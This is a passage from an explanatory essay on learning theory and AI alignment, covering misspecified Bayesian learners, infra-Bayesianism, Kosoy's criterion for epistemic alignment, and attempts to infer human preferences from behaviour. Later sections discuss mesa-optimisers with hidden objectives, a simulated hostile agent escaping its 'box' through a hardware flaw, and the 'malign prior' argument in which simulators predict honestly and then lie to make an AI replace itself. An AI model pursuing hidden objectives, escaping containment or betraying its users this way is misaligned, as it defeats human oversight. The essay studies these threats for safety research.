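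Even a hypothesis that clearly wins may be a bad guide to action, because the divergence doesn't measure what is at stake. Suppose it rains in a town on 60% of days, and the flood pump fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the rain. Hypothesis A gives the correct chance of rain but puts the chance of a pump failure at one in 100,000. Hypothesis B gives the correct chance of a pump failure but puts the chance of rain at 50%. The divergence is about 0.005 bits per day for A and 0.029 for B. After three years of records, A's expected lead is about 26 bits, or odds of about 70 million to 1.

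If a failure costs \$1 million and a precaution that prevents it costs \$100 a day, the town should take the precaution, which saves an average of \$1,000 a day before its cost. Under A, the expected saving is only \$10 a day, so a learner that trusts A will skip the precaution. An engineer who ruled out A from the start, because no pump is that reliable, would reject the learner's conclusion given the same evidence. More records of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in A.

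### Two coins that are not random

Berk's result doesn't cover data with a pattern over time. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a learner that assumes every toss of a coin is independent, with some fixed bias, and starts with all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, this learner puts the chance of another head at

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

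If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate converges on 1/2, the best value available in the class. The coin-only learner in the first section similarly settled on one flash in seven.

Now suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. By the end of each run, the learner assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that has just been repeating, but the next run consists entirely of the other outcome. For example, after the run of 1,024 heads, the record contains 1,365 heads and 682 tails. The next 2,048 tosses are all tails, and the learner expects heads on the first 683 of them. By the end of that run it expects tails, but the next 4,096 tosses are all heads.

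The learner's errors come in longer and longer stretches, and its estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The share of heads never settles, so no bias is closest to the truth in the long run. The simple rule "the next toss will match the last one" would be wrong only once per run.

### When Bayesian inference favours the worse hypothesis

Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that when none of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses is true, it may fail to find the best one, however much independent data it gets.

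The learner must label examples 0 or 1, using an infinite list of classifiers. The first classifier is good and mislabels 20% of examples. All the others are bad. Suppose that 70% of examples are hard, and that each bad classifier labels these as if by coin flip, getting half of them right. The bad classifiers are always right on the easy examples, so each mislabels 35% of examples overall.

After 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard, a given bad classifier has a chance of about $2^{-7000}$ of having got them all right. But the list is endless, and a classifier somewhere around position $2^{7000}$ will have done so. The prior gives the classifier at position $k$ a weight of roughly $1/k$, so this lucky classifier starts about 7,000 bits behind. The good classifier loses about 7,200 bits for its roughly 2,000 errors. The lucky classifier therefore ends up about 200 bits ahead, even though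 it will get 35% of new examples wrong. With more data it will start to fail, but another lucky one further down the list will replace it.

Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner which averages its hypotheses by weight can fail in the same way. Their argument yields a gap of at most about 16 percentage points between the learner's error rate and the best classifier's, reached when the best classifier errs on 20% of examples. The result holds even if the best classifier starts with a prior weight of 99%, which would guarantee success if the truth were among the hypotheses. The learner fails because each hypothesis assumes its classifier is equally likely to err on every input, when some inputs are harder than others.

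A learner can avoid this failure by using the bound from the first section, which limits how far a hypothesis's true error can exceed its training error. This margin depends on the hypothesis's prior weight. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner which picks the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and margin will approach the best error rate in the class, even when the class is misspecified. In the example, the lucky classifier has no training errors but a margin of about 49 points. The good classifier, with a prior weight of 1/2, has 20% training error and a margin of about 2 points, so the learner picks it because its sum is only about 22 points.

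The endless list of coin-flipping classifiers is artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same problem in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. In their main experiment, each observation has 50 random inputs and an output equal to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The learner averages over models that use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. When the data fit its assumptions, the learner does very well.

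They then replaced about half of the observations with points at which every input and the output are exactly zero, and increased the noise in the rest to keep the overall level the same. The new points lie exactly on the line that the learner should find, but they have no noise, and its models all assume that the noise is the same everywhere. The learner shifted its weight to models with far too many inputs, and over the first 100 observations its squared error was about three times that of the best model in the class. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer when 100 inputs were available instead of 50.

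This happened even though the learner's total penalty in bits stayed close to that of the best hypothesis, as the bound from the first section guarantees whether or not the truth is in the class. A weighted average of many bad models can assign good probabilities overall and still give poor central estimates. When the class does not contain the truth, a learner can therefore be good at assigning probabilities without giving its user what they want.

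Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, raises each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 and learns the power from the data. In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves, it chose a power of about 0.4, so one bit of evidence counted as 0.4 bits. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and only slightly worse in the main experiment when the model was right. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data do the same. Grünwald and Langford note that this kind of trouble can't arise in the long run if the class of classifiers has finite VC dimension.

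### Why the real world is outside the class

A statistician who suspects that a model is wrong can often add the missing hypothesis, but an AI that acts in the open world can't fully do this, for two reasons.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls the first problem irreflexivity, meaning that a learner can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation to run than the learner has. The AI's hardware is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to include the AI, the model it is running, and everything else. The same problem arises when an AI predicts its own future versions.

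The second reason is size. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that any family of distributions that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy made this point as a criticism of Bayesian agents, which are certain that the world can be computed with few resources because all their hypotheses can. That certainty is mistaken, and no evidence can change it. Solomonoff's prior avoids the mistake only because it is incomputable.

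A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner needn't simulate a process to identify it. Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions it is querying. Given a network of points, one returns the size of the largest group in which all points are linked to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But if the learner submits a network of $n$ points in which every pair is linked, the first function returns $n$ and the second returns 1, so one query is enough to tell them apart.

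Kosoy accepted the example but thought it mostly beside the point, because outside contrived cases, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to run. It is very unlikely that someone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right, but it only shows that the true hypothesis will be missing. Whether the AI does badly as a result depends on what the class leaves out, since a model can be useful without being exact, as when engineers build bridges using models that ignore atoms.

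### Agents that model each other

A learner's approximations of the world can easily get other agents wrong, because those agents respond to what the learner does. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that if program A simulates B to predict it, and B simulates A, neither simulation can finish. Nor can any procedure predict the output of every program, because someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts.

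Game theorists met this problem in the 1990s. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs and assigns some prior probability to the strategies the others are actually using. The second assumption is called a grain of truth.

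Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show how easily a hypothesis class can stop containing the truth. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in any single round by defecting. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until betrayed, and then defect forever. The best reply to that belief is a strategy of the same type, so each player's real strategy is one that the other considered. If both players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider. Each player then gives zero probability to what the other actually does, despite considering more strategies than before.

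For over twenty years, researchers had solutions only for small classes like this one, and several proofs showed that some desirable combinations of properties were impossible. Leike and colleagues found a large class by allowing strategies to consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the chance that a program will output 1, even if the program consults the oracle itself. Such a program could ask which output is more likely and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. Here it flips a fair coin, so the program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and neither answer is wrong.

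*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Its class contains every computable strategy as well as the best replies to reasonable priors over the class. Bayesian players with such priors approach equilibrium in any known repeated game. If the game is also unknown, they may never explore enough, for the reasons given in the previous section. Players who use Thompson sampling still approach equilibrium, because they pick a hypothesis at random from the posterior and act on it for a while.

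Consistent beliefs among agents that reason about each other are therefore possible in principle. But the strategies are only limit-computable, which means a program's guesses eventually come as close as one likes to the right answer, but the program can't compute how close they are. The result therefore guarantees nothing for an AI with a fixed computing budget.

### Sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, assumes that no hypothesis will describe the world exactly. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the world behaves in some way that the set allows. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered coin toss lands heads, with no restriction on the odd-numbered tosses. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a household robot can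 describe its own movements fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can only give a range of probabilities for the people around it.

The agent values an action at its worst case within the set. If $\Psi$ is the set and $f$ is the reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

It then picks the action whose worst case is best. With the coin above, it would bet heads on even tosses and decline to bet on odd ones.

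*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the benefit with a betting game. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The player may bet on the answer or refuse. A correct bet wins \$1.10, and a wrong one loses \$1. Bob, a Bayesian, believes his choice of bet has no influence on whether he is right. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or five cents a round, so he bets.

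But Omega knows the answers and can predict how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time. In all other cases Omega asks him one that he will get wrong, so his real expected result is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1.10) - \tfrac{3}{4}(1) = -0.475,$$

a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, doesn't commit to a single view of how Omega chooses. Her set includes every way of choosing, so for any bet she considers, the worst case is a loss. Refusing is worth zero, and she refuses.

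The example is less damaging to Bayes' rule than it first appears, because a Bayesian who gave some weight to "Omega picks the question I will get wrong" would lose a few rounds, update, and stop betting. Bob keeps losing because he has ruled that hypothesis out. Ingrid is protected from Omega without having to think of its particular trick in advance, which is an advantage when the other party is harder to model than oneself.

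### What the theory can guarantee

Caution within each hypothesis would be of little use if the agent couldn't learn which hypothesis was true. Appel and Kosoy prove that in many cases it can. In their setting, an agent acts over $T$ rounds against an environment that may change its behaviour at any time and may respond to the agent's past actions, as long as it stays within the limits of a true hypothesis $M$. They measure regret against the best reward per round that $M$ guarantees, written $V_M$:

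$$\text{regret} = \max_{\theta \text{ allowed by } M} \left( T \cdot V_M - \text{expected total reward under } \theta \right).$$

They find conditions that determine which classes allow regret to grow as $T$ raised to some power below one. For one standard type of problem, with a limited number of states and repeated episodes, their bound on regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, while the best previous bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. When the number of episodes increases from 10,000 to a million, the new bound on average regret per episode shrinks tenfold and the old one less than fivefold.

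A hypothesis that guarantees little reward sets a low standard for the agent. If $M$ guarantees 0.6 per round and some other action would yield 0.9 in the real environment, an agent that gets 0.6 forever has no regret by this standard. The set-up also has no traps, because $M$ offers the same guarantee in every round whatever the agent did before. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its $\sqrt{T}$ rate. There is also a gap between their upper and lower bounds on regret.

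*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without actions. Each hypothesis lists the possible outcomes in each situation, without probabilities, and the learner's prediction is also a list of outcomes. For example, the rules of a programming language determine which symbols may come next in a file, but not which one the programmer will type. A prediction is a mistake if it omits the actual outcome (overconfidence) or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out (underconfidence).

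Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over $N$ predictions must stay below a constant, grow as $\sqrt{N}$, or grow in proportion to $N$, depending on the hypothesis class. For a million predictions, $\sqrt{N}$ is a thousand, so a learner in the $\sqrt{N}$ case would still be right nearly all the time. This case doesn't occur in ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis names a single outcome.

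However, vaguer hypotheses are harder to learn. An ordinary learner with 1,024 hypotheses, one of them true, can avoid making more than ten mistakes by predicting what most of its remaining hypotheses predict, so that each mistake eliminates at least half of them. In one of Kosoy's examples, each hypothesis forbids a single outcome in a single situation and allows everything else. With 1,024 of these, the learner may have to make 1,023 mistakes. Each overconfident prediction eliminates only one hypothesis, and the learner never discovers that a prediction was underconfident, because the actual outcome was among those it allowed.

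Kosoy's theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, as does Appel and Kosoy's. But a hypothesis that describes only part of the world's behaviour is much more likely to be true than a complete description.

### Is it too cautious, or still too detailed?

Critics of infra-Bayesianism object that an agent that plans for the worst case will be far too cautious. Suppose a hypothesis leaves open whether a meteor will destroy the Earth tomorrow. Working for the future is worth 100 if there is no meteor and 0 if there is one, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 1 either way. The worst case is 0 for working and 1 for saying goodbye, so the agent spends the day saying goodbye, however unlikely the meteor is.

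The usual reply is that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and still averages across hypotheses by weight, as a Bayesian does. If it gives 99% of its weight to a hypothesis that rules the meteor out and 1% to the one that leaves it open, work is worth 99 times as much as goodbyes. Every day without a disaster is also evidence for hypotheses that limit how bad things can get. This answers the objection as long as the prior contains enough of these hypotheses, so the choice of prior matters as much here as it does for a Bayesian.

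A more troubling criticism concerns a version called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which applies to agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent acts as if no event had negative value, so it would torture someone to get a child an ice cream. One explanation is that the agent assumes the parts of the universe it can't observe are already full of every kind of suffering. If each extra copy of an experience counts for less than the last, causing one more adds almost no harm. Kosoy agrees that this is a serious problem, but replies that it depends on the added assumption that anything at all might be simulated somewhere, and that this assumption may turn out to be unnecessary. Kosoy also does not propose building an AI on the theory as it stands.

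Other critics doubt that infra-Bayesianism solves the original problem. To act well, an agent needs hypotheses that guarantee good results from particular actions, and in a complicated world those may have to be almost as detailed as the complete descriptions they replace. Defenders answer that the agent needs to know only some simple, easily computed properties of the world, such as how the even-numbered tosses land, and can leave the rest open.

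Neither side has settled this, and the 2025 theorems can't settle it, because they take the class as given. A class can always include a true hypothesis, such as "anything can happen", but that hypothesis guarantees nothing, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer any action. Each restriction that makes a hypothesis more useful also makes it more likely to be false. The approach will work for a real AI only if some hypotheses about the real world are true, compact enough to learn, and strong enough to act on. Nobody has yet written down a class that clearly contains such a hypothesis.

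## What would it mean for an AI's beliefs to be aligned with its user's?

So far, the standard for a learner has been the truth, or the best approximation its hypothesis class allows. Someone deciding whether to run an AI can't apply that standard directly, because they don't know which hypothesis is true. They can only use their own beliefs to judge how the AI is likely to behave.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* builds a definition of alignment from this position. It relies on a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the user prefers. Under Kosoy's Criterion A, an AI is aligned if it maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, using the user's beliefs to calculate the expectation. In symbols, it follows the policy

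$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{user}}}\left[\, U_{\text{user}} \mid \pi \,\right],$$

where a policy $\pi$ fixes what the AI does after every possible series of observations. An AI that comes close to this maximum is approximately aligned. Kosoy's argument for the criterion is that a rational person with this utility function and these beliefs, choosing which AI to run, would choose one that satisfies it.

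The utility function $U_{\text{user}}$ and the prior $P_{\text{user}}$ both come from the user, and an AI can get either one wrong. Kosoy calls a match in values axiological alignment and a match in beliefs epistemic alignment. An AI can have exactly its user's values and still fail the criterion because it starts from a different prior.

### The same values with different beliefs

Suppose an AI could release an engineered microbe that clears pollution from lakes. Nobody can recall the microbe afterwards. The release is worth 1 if the microbe is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The AI and its user agree on all of this, but the user thinks there is a 1% chance that the microbe is unsafe, while the AI puts the chance at 0.001%. The expected value of a release is

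$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -9.01$$

for the user and

$$0.99999 \times 1 - 0.00001 \times 1{,}000 \approx +0.99$$

for the AI. The user would refrain, and the AI goes ahead.

The break-even point is a risk of about 0.1%, and one estimate is above it while the other is below. The estimates are about ten bits apart, which was also the prior advantage of the fair coins in the first section. Ten heads in a row were enough to overcome that advantage, but here the most informative observation is the release itself.

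A good outcome wouldn't show that the AI's prior was sound, because the release goes well 99 times in 100 even if the user's estimate is right. But under that estimate, the chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions like this one is 63%. The AI's choice also doesn't show whether its beliefs or its values are misaligned with the user's. An AI that shared the user's 1% estimate but valued the disaster at only −1 would also release the microbe, because its expected gain would be 0.98.

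In a 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with badly mistaken beliefs could still be competent enough to do a lot of harm. He treated an AI's epistemology (in Bayesian terms, its prior) as a design choice separate from its goals, and worried about an epistemology that makes an AI effective in most situations but fails on one crucial matter. For example, an AI whose prior gives zero probability to an infinite universe would reject every theory that implied one, whatever astronomers observed, but it could still be very good at engineering or strategy. Bostrom also pointed out that many priors in the literature rule out an uncomputable universe, with consequences that nobody understands well.

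He was more hopeful about epistemology than about some other design choices, because plentiful evidence tends to erase moderate differences between priors. As the second section showed, that depends on whether the evidence bears on the disagreement and arrives before an irreversible decision, which may not happen in the microbe example.

### Why the user's beliefs rather than better ones?

Kosoy proposes that an AI should start from its user's beliefs and then update them on evidence the user doesn't have. This would let the AI's beliefs be aligned with the user's while it still knows more than the user, as we hope it will.

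Suppose the AI can run laboratory trials before deciding whether to release the microbe. A safe microbe always passes a trial, and an unsafe one passes half the time, so each pass provides one bit of evidence that the microbe is safe. An AI that starts at the user's 1% and sees ten passes will estimate the risk at about 0.001%. It then releases the microbe, and the user would agree given the same results. The other AI was dangerous because it held this same estimate, but here the trials justify it.

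The user can see the advantage before the trials begin. An AI that releases the microbe only after ten passes has an expected value, by the user's beliefs, of

$$0.99 \times 1 - \frac{0.01}{1{,}024} \times 1{,}000 \approx 0.98.$$

That compares with 0 for doing nothing and −9.01 for an AI that releases the microbe straight away.

A user might still prefer to give the AI a more accurate prior, but they have no neutral way to identify one. By the user's own beliefs, every other prior has a higher expected penalty than theirs, and the difference is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the user's prior. (For the estimate of 0.001%, the difference is only about 0.09 bits, which again shows how poorly this measure reflects the stakes.) If the user believes a toxicologist judges such risks better than they do, an AI that starts from the user's beliefs will treat the toxicologist's opinion as strong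 evidence.

The AI also has to avoid counting evidence twice. Suppose the user arrived at 1% after seeing ten passes. If the AI starts at 1% and updates on the same ten passes, it will arrive at 0.001% without learning anything new. It should either start from what the user believed before the trials or leave those trials out of its update.

### Users who are mistaken, incoherent or divided

If the user is wrong about something that the evidence can settle, and hasn't given the truth a probability of zero, an aligned AI will correct the mistake. Bostrom similarly thought an AI should share our fundamental principles of reasoning but form its own opinions about everything else. Many of our opinions come from carelessness or missing information, and an AI that applied our principles more consistently would reject them.

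Criterion A gives no protection if the user's prior is wrong and no evidence arrives in time to correct it. If the user wrongly thinks the microbe has a 0.001% chance of being unsafe, an AI that counts as aligned under this criterion will release it without trials. The user could hardly have chosen differently given those beliefs, but everyone else who depends on the lakes might reasonably want a stricter standard.

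Small differences between the two priors may not matter. A user who puts the risk at 1% and an AI that puts it at 0.2% would both refrain. In discussing a particular design, Kosoy expects an AI's prior to differ from its user's about as much as two versions of Solomonoff's prior for different machines differ from each other. She thinks this difference would be harmless if there were no traps, and that because there are traps, it matters, "but perhaps not critically."

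Incoherent users are harder to deal with, because the criterion assumes that the user has a utility function and a set of probabilities. Many critics say that people have neither. Kosoy replies that we usually recognise our irrational behaviour and change it once someone points it out, which suggests that it reflects noise or limited thinking time more than our real preferences. She also argues that anyone who calls an AI "good" or "safe" is already assuming that people have more or less definite values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though it has no exact definition, since it isn't clear which particles belong to the sun.

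The comparison works when the vagueness is too small to affect the answer. But if a user puts the risk from the microbe at 1% when asked one way and 0.01% when asked another, the release has an expected value of −9.01 on the first answer and +0.90 on the second, so Criterion A gives opposite results depending on how the question is worded. Kosoy accepts that the theory may need extending to cover people whose preferences change over time or who are better described as several agents in one, but she prefers to understand the simple case first.

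The criterion doesn't cover groups of users. Suppose 20 people share the same values, but one puts the risk at 1% and the other 19 put it at 0.001%. Their average estimate is about 0.05%, which is low enough to favour the release. Nash bargaining instead maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. If nothing is released without an agreement, and the release is the only other option, the cautious person can block it, because they expect it to leave them worse off.

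*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses Nash bargaining for a related problem, in which the AI is unsure who its user is. It leaves groups of users as an exercise for the reader, suggesting speculatively that the AI might bring about cooperation among everyone who could influence the creation of that AI or similar ones. The lack of a worked-out method for groups is a large gap for any AI whose actions affect millions of people, since their beliefs about the risks are likely to differ at least as much as those of the 20 users.

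### Learned models with their own objectives

Criterion A also covers a danger that alignment researchers usually describe in other terms. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The person who designed a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle was an optimiser, but the cap itself isn't, because it doesn't search for anything.

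Training algorithms are optimisers, since they search for network weights that score well on an objective the designers chose. The best network they find may itself run a search, perhaps by comparing plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Nobody writes down its objective, which is one that led to good scores in training. The inner alignment problem is to match this objective to the training objective. The outer alignment problem is to match the training objective to what the designers want, and Kosoy considers it more or less the same as axiological alignment.

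Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner misalignment with an AI that learns to reach the door of a maze. Every door in training is red. Afterwards, the AI enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. It may head for the door or, just as skilfully, for the red objects.

This choice is like the one between $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the first section. "Doors earn the reward" and "red things earn the reward" fit the training data equally well, so the AI's choice between them depends on its prior. An AI that shares the user's prior, which favours doors, will look for the blue door, but one whose prior favours red things will go to the red objects.

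Kosoy makes a general version of this argument. In learning theory, the models that a training process can produce are the hypotheses in its class, so a harmful learned model is a hypothesis that the algorithm converged to. An AI whose starting beliefs differ enough from the user's may converge to a hypothesis the user would reject, and this hypothesis may lead to catastrophic actions, for example because it contains a hostile agent. If the AI instead starts from the user's beliefs and updates them correctly, it won't adopt such a hypothesis, so Kosoy claims that epistemic alignment implies inner alignment. The reverse isn't true, since the AI that released the microbe needn't have contained a mesa-optimiser.

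The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists the emergence of a hidden optimiser among the failures that learning theory could help explain.

Kosoy's implication is sound for an AI that satisfies the criterion, but it doesn't show how to build one. It assumes that the AI's behaviour follows from its prior and its evidence. In the first section, the learner that searched by trial and error stayed with "always dark" even though its prior favoured the true pattern. A training process that searches imperfectly might likewise settle on a mesa-optimiser that had almost no weight in the user's prior, or even in the designers' intended prior.

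A more basic objection comes from some alignment researchers, who suspect that an AI can't invent useful new concepts just by reweighting a list of hypotheses. It may have to direct its own thinking, pursuing promising ideas and dropping others. The process of constructing hypotheses would then already be goal-directed, and a proof that such an AI satisfied Criterion A would have to deal with the inner alignment problem directly. If these researchers are right, epistemic alignment is a useful way to state the problem but doesn't make it any easier.

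### An AI that is sure computations are harmless

In one of Kosoy's two examples of epistemic misalignment, the AI comes to believe that hostile simulators control what it observes. In the other, the AI has a false belief about its own computer.

The AI in this example can act on the outside world and can also run any program and observe the output. Kosoy calls it a metacognitive agent. It finds out by experiment what a program will output, and it uses the answers to plan better. Kosoy's funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists such agents among her group's main research areas, partly because they may help explain how an agent can deal with traps.

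The theory is simpler if we assume that running a program does nothing except produce its output. If running programs involves no traps, an AI that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by running them. The assumption holds for most programs, but some code could exploit a hardware flaw, and an AI whose prior gives this possibility zero probability will never take it into account.

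An AI with that prior would run any program whose output had even slight value, including a detailed simulation of a hostile agent. Kosoy worries that the simulated agent could escape from the "box", the restricted environment meant to contain it. Suppose a user gave an escape a one-in-a-million chance and valued it at −1,000,000. The user would run the program only if its output was worth more than about 1, whereas the AI would run it even if the output was worth only 0.001. Running a million harmless programs wouldn't expose the error, because the AI's predictions about all of them would be correct.

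Giving side effects some positive weight is the obvious fix, but the AI's internal experiments would then include possible traps, and the guarantee that it can learn by running programs would no longer hold in its simple form. Kosoy suggests slightly randomising the code each time, which might recover some guarantee, presumably because an exploit often depends on exact details. She also notes that allowing for side effects in the prior could make the AI less capable, and that nobody yet knows by how much.

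### Working out what a person believes and wants

To satisfy Criterion A, an AI needs the user's utility function and beliefs, and no one can write either down in full. The natural alternative is to infer them from behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour isn't enough to determine them, even with a preference for simple explanations.

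"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An explanation fits if $p(R)$ equals the person's actual behaviour, and every reward function fits with some planner. For example, someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be fairly good at getting what they like. They may also hate coffee and be consistently terrible at avoiding it, want nothing and act from fixed habit, or be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do.

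More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI that picks the wrong explanation can do great harm. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

A preference for simplicity may favour strange explanations of a person's behaviour, though it would normally rule them out. Given any explanation that fits, a short program can recover the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can then turn the behaviour into "wants nothing and acts from habit" or "wants to do exactly this", so these explanations are at most a few bits more complex than the simplest one possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so "loves coffee and pursues it" and "hates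 coffee and fails to avoid it" are about equally simple.

The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including details such as why an irrelevant number influences people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is more complex, and their results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. But if it were 1,000 bits longer than the "habit" explanation, a simplicity prior would give it odds of $2^{-1000}$ relative to that explanation, and no observation of the person's behaviour would change those odds.

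People nevertheless read each other's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we didn't learn these from observation alone. An AI can learn its user's values only if its prior about people already contains similar assumptions, so the two halves of Criterion A aren't independent.

Kosoy disagrees that inferring values from behaviour is hopeless. She proposes judging an explanation by how well the person's behaviour achieves the supposed goal and how short the goal's description is. For a strong chess player, "win the game" is a short description, but a program that plays as well may be very long, so the goal explains a lot. "Make exactly these moves" explains almost nothing, because it takes about as long to describe as the play itself. "Lose" is also a poor explanation, because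 the player does badly at it, and so is having no goal, because any program would do equally well.

This excludes all the strange explanations by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann say that some assumption of this kind about the planner is necessary, and this one is reasonable and much simpler than a complete theory of human bias. It is unclear whether it is enough to pick out one set of values. Kosoy conjectured that for a perfect agent it would be, up to unimportant differences, but later noted that the conjecture as stated is false, although other versions may hold. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also notes that the inference is exact only for a perfect agent, which needs no help, and that for anyone else its errors might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. Kosoy hopes to overcome this problem by giving the AI more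 computing power than the person has.

Kosoy's proposal first assumes that the AI already knows the person's prior. If the AI has to infer beliefs and values together, a further ambiguity arises, because expected utility depends on each outcome's probability multiplied by its value. A user who refuses to release the microbe may think there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000, or a 0.001% chance of losing 1,000,000. Both products are 10, and with a slight adjustment to the value of the gain, both possibilities lead to identical choices. She suggests that the AI should try to recover only the product, which is enough to determine what the person would choose.

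An AI that instead assumes the user shares its own beliefs can badly misjudge what the user values. Suppose a man takes a shortcut across a frozen lake. The shortcut is worth 1 to him, drowning is worth −10,000, and he thinks the ice has a one in 100,000 chance of breaking. The AI knows that the chance is one in ten. If it assumes that he knows this too, it will conclude that he considers drowning less than nine times as bad as missing a shortcut, and it may risk his life for a small benefit.

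## Can a hypothesis in the prior itself be an agent with its own aims?

In Kosoy's other example of epistemic misalignment, an AI comes to believe that hostile simulators control what it observes. This example is based on an argument that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in 2016. Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior is malign because, when someone uses it for an important decision, much of its weight may go to hypotheses whose predictions come from agents with their own aims. These agents need no access to the AI because they exist inside the programs that the prior treats as hypotheses.

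### How a short program could contain an adversary

The argument starts from the fact that a very short program can run a whole universe. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programs for it range from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps", which turns the universe's history into a string of predictions. With the shortest program, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu estimates that a universe that produces intelligent life would take 10 to 1,000 bytes, but the low end is a guess. Ten live cells can start a pattern that grows forever, but such a pattern is still far from intelligent life.

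Solomonoff's prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate a universe for long enough that life evolves and spreads. If some of the inhabitants discover that their physics is very simple, they could infer that their universe has a lot of weight for anyone who predicts with such a prior, and that events at easily described places in it count as predictions. If they want to influence other universes, they could try to do so by controlling what happens at those places.

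They would simulate other universes, look for an AI that is about to use the prior for an important decision, and write the data this AI has received at one of these easily described places. The program containing them then predicts the AI's data correctly and keeps its weight. When they choose, they write something false instead. In episode 14 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy suggests they might write that something horrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with a different program, and that something wonderful will happen if it does. By the time the AI could discover that this was false, it would already have replaced itself with a program that serves the simulators.

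An explicit instruction to switch from correct predictions to lies would make a program longer. Xu argues that the treachery needs no such instruction, because the program specifies only the physics, and the inhabitants decide for themselves to predict well first and lie later.

### Bridge rules and the count in bits

A hypothesis that starts with a 128-bit penalty is no threat if an honest hypothesis is shorter. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the honest hypothesis being long, which it might be because of what Kosoy calls bridge rules.

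A hypothesis in Solomonoff's prior has to output the learner's own data, such as the pixels from its camera. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, so to be a valid hypothesis they need extra rules, called bridge rules, that pick out the camera from everything else in the universe and translate the particles there into pixels. Kosoy expects the bridge rules to be far more complex than the laws.

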